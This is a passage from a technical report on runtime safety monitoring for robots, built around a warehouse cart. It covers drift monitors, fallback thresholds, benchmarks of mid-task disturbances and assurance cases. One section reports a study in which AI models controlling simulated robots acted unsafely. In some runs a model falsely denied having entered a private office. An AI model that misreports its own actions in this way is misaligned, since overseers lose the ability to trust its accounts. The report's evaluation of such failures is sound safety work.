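Suppose a brake pad is wearing down and the cart's average stopping distance grows by 1 centimetre a day. Every night the cart refits its model and an uncertainty set that allows the average to be off by 3 centimetres. The next day's stops are about 1 centimetre too long, well inside the set, so the monitor doesn't raise an alarm. After 100 days the cart takes an extra metre to stop, and the monitor still hasn't raised an alarm. If the cart had also kept a frozen copy of the first day's model and set, its average stopping distance would have been outside that set by the fourth day.

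The model predicts well here, and the monitor correctly reports that the world matches it, but nothing now compares the cart's braking with how it is supposed to brake. ARCADE could lose the same evidence of a departure from intended behavior in a different way, because it would adjust θ to fit a faulty speed sensor as readily as a lighter payload. Banerjee and Goan froze the networks in their walking robot to prevent this kind of loss.

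Limiting the correction also helps. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) keeps the original controller and adds a learned correction whose influence stays within fixed bounds. The cart could also use the size of such a correction to decide when to request maintenance. If the designers let the correction lengthen the predicted stop by at most 20 centimetres, the correction for the worn pad reaches that limit after 20 days, while the cart still has most of its braking power.

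Someone eventually has to reset a frozen reference. If a contractor resurfaces the floor, every later stop will differ from the old reference, and its alarm will no longer be informative. The cart's stopping distances aren't enough to decide whether to reset it, because a smoother floor and a worn brake pad may lengthen them by the same amount. An engineer therefore has to inspect the brakes before resetting the reference.

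## Choosing the response and testing the whole system

After an engineer rebuilds the guarantee and resets the reference, the cart still needs a rule for how to respond the next time its evidence changes. The table below is this report's own synthesis of the evidence on monitors, fallbacks and adaptation, not a published procedure.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| No alarm, familiar input | Chance-constrained control with the current uncertainty set |
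| No alarm, unfamiliar input | Widen the set, slow down or ask a person for help |
| Alarm, cause not yet known | Fallback |
| Alarm, change located, new set verified | Adapt the model and resume work under the new set |
| Alarm, cause still unclear after investigation | Stay in fallback, or probe if the probe is safe under every remaining model |

The rows describe what the cart has evidence for, which can differ from what is true. A freshly mopped aisle that looks dry belongs in the first row until the cart brakes on it. The cart can therefore work normally when the first row applies, but the world may still have changed.

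In the second row, widening the set makes the monitor slower to detect a change or unable to detect it, because its bets must be fair for the wider set. This happened when a margin of ±0.2 included the wind. A cart entering a new hall should widen its set for that hall only and narrow it again as stops accumulate.

Asking for help also takes time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how engineers can justify deploying robots, recommends that a handover message to the operator include the robot's state, the hazard, the task, the available actions and the time remaining. The cart should already be slow or stationary when it sends that message, because nobody can read it in the half second before a crossing.

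"Located" in the fourth row includes finding that the fault is in the speed sensor, not the floor. The right repair is then to replace the sensor and keep the old braking model, because refitting the model would build the sensor's error into every later prediction.

### What a needless stop may cost

How sure the cart should be before it stops depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that continuing to drive in a changed world costs 1,000 on average, in damage and injury, and that a stop costs 10 in lost work. These figures are invented for illustration. If p is the probability that the world has changed, continuing has an expected cost of 1,000·p and stopping costs 10 either way. Stopping is cheaper when

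p > 10 / 1,000 = 1%.

A cart that waits until a change is more likely than not will wait far too long.

The calculation assumes that a stop always prevents the harm. If it fails to do so in a fraction f of changed worlds, the threshold becomes

p > 10 / (1,000 · (1 − f)).

In the black-ice simulation by Kim and colleagues, hard braking alone failed in 62 to 78 percent of trials. With f = 0.7, the threshold rises to 3.3 percent. It rises because this fallback is less useful, not because driving on is safer, so an engineer would gain more from a better fallback than from fine-tuning the threshold. Stopping can also be harmful, for example when a robot is supporting a person. If the loss from stopping is 200, stopping is the better choice only above 20 percent.

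A betting monitor reports wealth, which isn't a probability of change. Bayes' rule converts one into the other if the designer can state how common changes are. In the simplest case, the bets match the actual wind and the alternative is a calm world at the nearest edge of the set. The wealth is then exactly the likelihood ratio between the two, and

odds of a change now = odds beforehand × wealth.

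If one run in 1,000 takes place in a changed world, a wealth of about 10 brings the probability that the current run is one of them to 1 percent. If the rate is one in 10,000, the wealth has to reach about 100. If it is one in 100, the probability is already 1 percent before the monitor's first bet. A change that common belongs inside the uncertainty set, where the controller allows for it from the start.

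### Two thresholds on one monitor

Adaptation needs more evidence than fallback, because a false adaptation discards a good model, while a false fallback only wastes a little time. One monitor can serve both. On the windy line of Kurečka and colleagues, the best bet on rightward moves increases log-wealth by 0.0507 per move. The table applies their growth formula and false-alarm limit to three thresholds, two of which (5 and 100) are not from their paper.

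| Wealth | Response | Rightward moves needed in the wind | Time at ten moves a second | Chance of ever reaching it if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Enter fallback | 32 | 3.2 s | at most 20% |
| 20 | The usual single alarm | 59 | 5.9 s | at most 5% |
| 100 | Begin adapting | 91 | 9.1 s | at most 1% |

The 20 percent chance of a false fallback covers the entire run, however long. With a penalty of 10 per stop, a first false fallback adds at most 2 to the expected penalty for a run. Adapting by mistake is a bigger loss, since the robot on the line needed 7,458 moves to learn its set. A threshold of 100 limits the expected loss from that mistake to about 75 moves per run, while relearning at a wealth of 5 would raise that limit to almost 1,500.

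Whether the early fallback is worthwhile depends on how often the wind blows. Suppose each move in an undetected wind carries an expected loss of 1, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident with a loss of 1,000. Entering fallback at a threshold of 5 instead of 20 avoids about 27 such moves. When there is no wind, it raises the limit on false fallbacks by 15 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of up to 1.5. If the actual false-fallback rates equal their limits, the lower threshold reduces the overall expected loss when more than about 5 percent of runs meet the wind.

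The two thresholds don't need separate shares of the false-alarm budget, because the wealth has to pass 5 on its way to 100. Suppose the robot has entered fallback on a false alarm. Its wealth at that moment is at most 5.6, since no single payoff multiplies it by more than 1.12, so the chance that it goes on to reach 100 is at most 5.6 percent.

A robot's wealth doesn't change while it stands still. To raise its wealth from 5 to 100, the robot has to keep gathering evidence during the fallback, by moving slowly or making safe probes. This takes 59 more moves if it can keep moving right, but about 141 if its fallback is to retreat to the left, where the wind is harder to detect. Reaching 100 only justifies starting to collect data for a new set. The robot still has to locate the change and verify that set before it resumes work.

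The times in the table are optimistic because they assume the monitor was built for the right wind. Learning the bets during the run doubled the detection time in the paper's comparison. Even at 3.2 seconds, a cart travelling at 2 m/s covers more than six metres before it enters fallback.

A betting monitor therefore can't protect anybody from an immediate hazard. That protection needs a separate layer that reacts to a single reading, such as a distance sensor wired to the brakes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns fast contact, balance and collision hazards to automatic protection on the robot itself, and recommends that this protection keep working when central monitoring or remote services fail. The fast layer relies on friction too, so its trigger distance has to allow for the most slippery floor the cart may drive on.

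### When the threshold matters more than the score

Many robots use a simpler method than a betting monitor to decide whether to act. A network classifies the scene, a score measures how uncertain the classification is, and the robot hands over to a fallback if the score exceeds a threshold. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) asked in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* how much the choice of score affects these decisions.

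The researchers compared seven scores on three collections of recorded human activities. Four of the scores use only the probabilities that the network assigns to each activity. Two come from running the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and one comes from an ensemble of three networks. Because the scores are on different scales, the researchers set each score's threshold so that the robot would act equally often with all seven.

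On EGO4D, a collection of first-person video, the other six scores led to the same decision as the simplest one in 97.8 to 99.5 percent of cases. Moving the threshold mattered far more than changing the score. Acting on all of the network's predictions gave an error rate of 36.5 percent, and acting only on the most confident tenth cut it to 19.9 percent. Swapping one simple score for another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

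All of this requires a reasonably accurate network. When the researchers trained on less data, the scores ranked errors weakly and inconsistently once the network's accuracy fell below a certain level. That level was about 33 percent on one collection, 58 percent on EGO4D and 70 percent on the third, so an engineer has to find it separately for each task.

To choose a threshold τ, Gaus and colleagues minimise

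J(τ) = C_err · Risk(τ) · Cov(τ) + C_def · (1 − Cov(τ)).

Cov(τ) is the share of cases in which the robot acts, Risk(τ) is the error rate among those actions, C_err is the cost of an error, and C_def is the cost of deferring to the fallback. The following table shows the result of this formula for the EGO4D error rates, with C_def set to 1.

| Cost of an error | Always act | Act on the most confident 10% | Never act |
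|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 20 | 7.30 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 100 | 36.50 | 2.89 | 1 |

The last row has the same ratio as the cart's costs of 1,000 and 10. At that ratio, acting makes sense only on predictions that are wrong less than 1 percent of the time. A network that is wrong on a fifth of its most confident 10 percent of predictions has few of those, if any, and changing the threshold can't fix that. When the researchers varied the cost ratio from 0.5 to 20, the best threshold fell from 1.0, which accepts every prediction, to 0.236, which defers most of them. The formula assigns every deferral the same cost and doesn't account for failures of the fallback.

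They also connected the network to a simulated robot that had to go left, straight or right through a narrow passage, with waiting as the fallback. As the robot acted more often, its collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and its average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. Four scores gave almost the same results when the robot acted equally often with each, about 40 percent of the time. Changing the fallback from waiting to driving straight ahead raised collisions and costs substantially.

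The simulation is limited. It converted the seven activities into three directions by taking the remainder of each label's number divided by three, so the activities had no real connection to the passage. Gaus and colleagues present it as a check on consequences, not an estimate of risk on a physical robot.

The scores failed to recognise new categories. The researchers removed a fifth of the activities from training and tested whether uncertainty was higher on those. On a test where guessing would get 0.5, the simplest score got 0.35, 0.49 and 0.42 on the three collections. On EGO4D, the network was more confident about activities it had never encountered, with an average top probability of 0.738 compared with 0.663 for familiar ones. A robot using that score would therefore act more readily on unfamiliar activities than on familiar ones. Making the rarest activities the new ones raised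 the result to 0.67, probably because they looked less like the rest.

The results are better for degraded inputs. With half the video frames missing, the score still ranked errors about as well as before. The paper also reports that a threshold set to accept 80 percent of clean EGO4D predictions cut the error rate on this damaged video from 38.8 to 11.5 percent. That can't be right if the robot still acted on about 80 percent of cases. About 39 of every 100 predictions would be wrong, so even if all 20 deferred predictions were wrong, 19 errors would remain among the 80 actions, an error rate of about 24 percent. Either the robot deferred much more often on damaged video or the 11.5 percent figure measures something else.

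The choice of signal sometimes matters. All seven scores depend only on the present input, so they miss a slippery floor just as ensemble disagreement does. An engineer can reasonably use whichever score takes the least compute to decide whether to trust a classification, but still needs to check outcomes to notice that the rules have changed.

### Changes in the middle of a task

Testing each part separately can't show how well the whole system responds. Suppose the monitor raises its alarm in time in 95 percent of cases, the diagnosis is right in 90 percent and the fallback works in 90 percent. All three would succeed 77 percent of the time if they were independent, but they aren't. A wet floor delays the alarm, because the evidence comes only when the cart brakes, and it also lengthens the emergency stop. So a test has to introduce the wet floor while the complete system is running.

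*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) does this for simulated robot arms. It introduces 22 kinds of change to eight tabletop tasks before the robot starts and 20 kinds while it is working, such as moving the target object, blocking the camera or interrupting the robot's commands. The researchers tested 17 robot policies, which succeeded in 63.8 to 98.5 percent of attempts in undisturbed conditions. Changes during the task lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points.

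Results for changes made before the task didn't predict results for changes made during it. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7 percent of attempts when the place to put the object was different from the start, but in only 29.2 percent when that place moved partway through. With camera changes, it did worse when the change came before the task, succeeding in 6.3 percent of attempts, compared with 60.8 percent when the change came during the task. A cart that works on a floor that has been wet all morning may still fail when the floor becomes wet between two stops.

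The benchmark also compared ways of responding after a change. The policy could continue as normal, pause, replay actions recorded in an undisturbed run, or move the arm back to where it was before the change. The table gives success rates in percent, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Policy | Undisturbed | Continue | Pause | Replay | Move back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 64.6 | 48.9 | 23.8 | 33.0 |
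| π0.5 | 93.3 | 73.8 | 92.7 | 49.7 | 74.5 |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3 | 61.6 | 89.7 | 44.8 | 62.5 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 70.1 | 94.4 | 49.2 | 69.7 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 72.2 | 98.2 | 49.2 | 74.7 |

Pausing brought four of the five policies almost back to their undisturbed performance. Some of the disturbances, such as a short delay or a passing obstruction, are temporary, so the pause may have outlasted them. The same pause hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance, so a pause can't be assumed safe for a policy without testing it on that policy. Replaying the old actions lowered average success for every policy, as one would expect when the world has changed since those actions were planned.

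These figures show how useful a response is once a change is known. The researchers introduced the changes themselves and then applied the responses, so the comparison leaves out late and missed alarms. It also measures only task completion and does not account for harm.

Combined changes caused the steepest losses. Three combinations cut success to between 9.2 and 12.9 percent across the same five policies, even though each policy succeeded at least 69.6 percent of the time with any one of the changes alone. Cosmos Policy, for example, succeeded 87.5 percent of the time with one change and 99.2 percent with another. If the two changes caused failures independently, its success rate with both would have been about 87 percent, but it was 12.9 percent. This is strong evidence that faults need to be tested together. However, five quite different policies all had success rates close to one in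 eight on a benchmark with eight tasks, so the combinations may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy.

Training on the kinds of change used in a test can raise a robot's score without making it robust in general. The researchers gave π0.5 ten extra demonstrations on each of eight training tasks, covering five kinds of change. On new tasks with the same kinds of change, its success rose from 19.8 to 96.3 percent with an obstacle in the path, but only from 8.1 to 20.8 percent with a shifted camera. An assessor should therefore reserve some kinds of change that the developers have had no chance to train on.

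### A test plan for the cart

For the cart, a test plan could start with the cases below. It is an illustration built from the failures in earlier experiments.

| What the tester changes | Correct outcome | Main thing to record |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Normal work throughout | False alarms per run |
| The lamps, but not the floor | Normal or slightly slower work | Needless stops |
| Brake wear that stays inside the set | No alarm, and stops within the guaranteed distance | Alarms and overruns |
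| A mopped floor outside the set | Fallback, then a diagnosis of changed dynamics | Stops and metres travelled before fallback |
| A speed sensor that reads low | Fallback, then a diagnosis of a sensor fault | Wrong diagnoses |
| The mopped floor and the sensor fault together | Fallback until both causes are clear | Remedies applied for the wrong fault |
| The floor dries during the fallback | Return to the stored dry-floor model after checks | Time until normal work resumes |

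The tester should try several sizes of change in both the third and fourth rows. A monitor that never raises an alarm passes the third row, and one that always raises an alarm passes the fourth. Changes just outside the set are especially important to test because they take longest to detect. The tester should also vary when the change begins, since some monitors react more slowly after a long quiet period.

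Each change needs several runs from the same starting state, with a different response in each, such as continuing, slowing down, stopping, or adapting immediately. Comparing the harm after each response shows whether the decision table is right for this cart, which detection rates alone can't show.

Counting collisions isn't enough, because a cart that never leaves its charger has none. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sorts trials by whether the robot completed the task and whether it stayed within its safety limits. The useful headline figure is the share of trials in which it did both. Among trials in which the cart stayed safe but didn't finish, the survey also separates justified interventions from unnecessary ones. A cart that crosses the aisle without hitting anybody but overruns its line by 60 centimetres has completed its task unsafely, yet an ordinary success rate would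 count that trial as a success.

The number of runs limits what the tester can claim. If n independent runs produce no collision, then with 95 percent confidence the true collision rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). So 59 clean runs support a claim that the rate is below 5 percent, 299 support below 1 percent, and 2,995 support below one in a thousand. The claim covers only the mix of conditions in those runs. The survey recommends grouping test cases by cause, because a hundred variations on a wet floor still test only one kind of failure. A tester who wants to make the 1 percent claim for each of the seven rows needs 299 collision-free runs per row.

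### Tests in words and tests with a body

Some robots now take their instructions from general-purpose AI models, and it is easy to ask such a model in writing what it would do. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, a December study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested how well these answers predict the model's behaviour. They gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot in the same situation.

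In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. They were much less safe when controlling the robot, often because they failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these are not rates to expect in a home. The important result is the gap between the written tests and the robot tests. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) also reports that models' refusals in chat don't carry over when the models control a robot, in a comparison that included a physical two-armed machine.

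A written question such as "What should you do on a wet floor?" gives the cart the diagnosis. During operation, the hard part is inferring from a stopping distance that the floor is wet. A written test skips everything from the sensors to the alarm and covers only the last row or two of the decision table.

The false denials suggest that a robot's own account of a run can be wrong, so a tester should take positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator's state or from separate instruments. The test data should also include the cart's log of its diagnosis, but as something to check.

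Results from simulation may not carry over to the real world. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, found that AI agents often called a baby in the scene a doll and carried on with the task, unless their instructions included a statement that the scene was real. The benchmark's main run therefore includes that statement. This makes the test more informative, but the main results then depend partly on a sentence that a robot in a real kitchen may not receive. Simulated braking has a simpler problem, because somebody has to choose how slippery a puddle is. Some of the cart's tests therefore have to take place on a real wet floor, at low speed and with nobody nearby.

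### What a safety argument should record

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a limited safety claim to its assumptions and evidence. One such claim is "This cart, with this software and these tyres, carries loads of up to 500 kilograms on these aisles with less than a 1 percent chance of an overrun per stop." Tests and proofs can provide evidence for or against this claim, and a monitor can detect when it doesn't hold, whereas "the cart is safe" is too broad to support.

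For each monitored condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying five things: the assumption, the signal and its update frequency, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person or system with authority to resolve the event. The table gives these for the cart's floor. The last four rows are additions based on the failures described earlier.

| Item | Example entry for the floor |
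|---|---|
| Assumption | Friction is at least 0.48 on every listed aisle. |
| Signal and update rate | Observed minus predicted stopping distance, once per stop |
| Threshold | A monitor wealth of 5 |
| Response and deadline | Limit speed to 1.2 m/s before the next crossing. |
| Authority | The shift supervisor, after inspecting the floor and the brakes |
| Evidence | Number, dates and locations of the stops behind the uncertainty set |
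| Blind spots | The monitor gains no evidence while the cart rolls without braking. |
| If the monitor itself fails | The same speed limit applies at once. |
| Reasons to reopen the claim | New flooring, tyres, brake pads, load limits or software |

The deadline is easy to leave out, but it determines whether the rest is useful. At 1.2 m/s, the cart can stop within its usual 0.42 metres on friction as low as about 0.18, not counting the brakes' reaction time. This speed protects the next crossing, but not the one where the cart first stopped late. The argument must include another protection for that crossing, such as extra clearance or a barrier.

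Entries that rely on the same assumption need a cross-reference. The normal margin, the emergency stop and the distance sensor's trigger may all use the same friction figure, so one puddle can invalidate all three. Counting them as three independent layers of protection would then overstate how well protected the system is.

The evidence row should also give separate figures for each situation. Suppose the cart has overrun once in 1,000 stops on dry aisles and three times in 10 stops on a damp ramp. The pooled failure rate is only 0.4 percent, but the rate on the ramp is 30 percent. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to keep such records. An engineer divides the operating conditions into situations, such as combinations of rain, wind and time of day, and the program keeps a separate safety record for each component in each situation.

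Each record has an explicit measure of how little is known,

u = W / (r + W),

where r is the number of observations in that situation and W is a constant, usually the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes, safe and unsafe, u is 1 before the first stop, 0.17 after ten stops and 0.002 after 1,000. A low failure count with a high u means that nobody has looked yet. If the cart can't tell which situation it is in, the program divides the observation among the candidates according to their probabilities. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a network that detects people and vehicles in driving images, where the separate records exposed weak situations and gaps in the data that a single failure rate concealed. They have not yet combined the records of several components, which the cart's chain of monitor, diagnosis and fallback would require.

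The method assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant. If a wet aisle looks dry, its stops go into the dry record, where three overruns among 1,000 good stops barely change the overall failure rate. The monitor's alarms therefore belong in the same record as the failure counts, and an unexplained alarm should suspend the claim for that aisle, even if its average failure rate is low.
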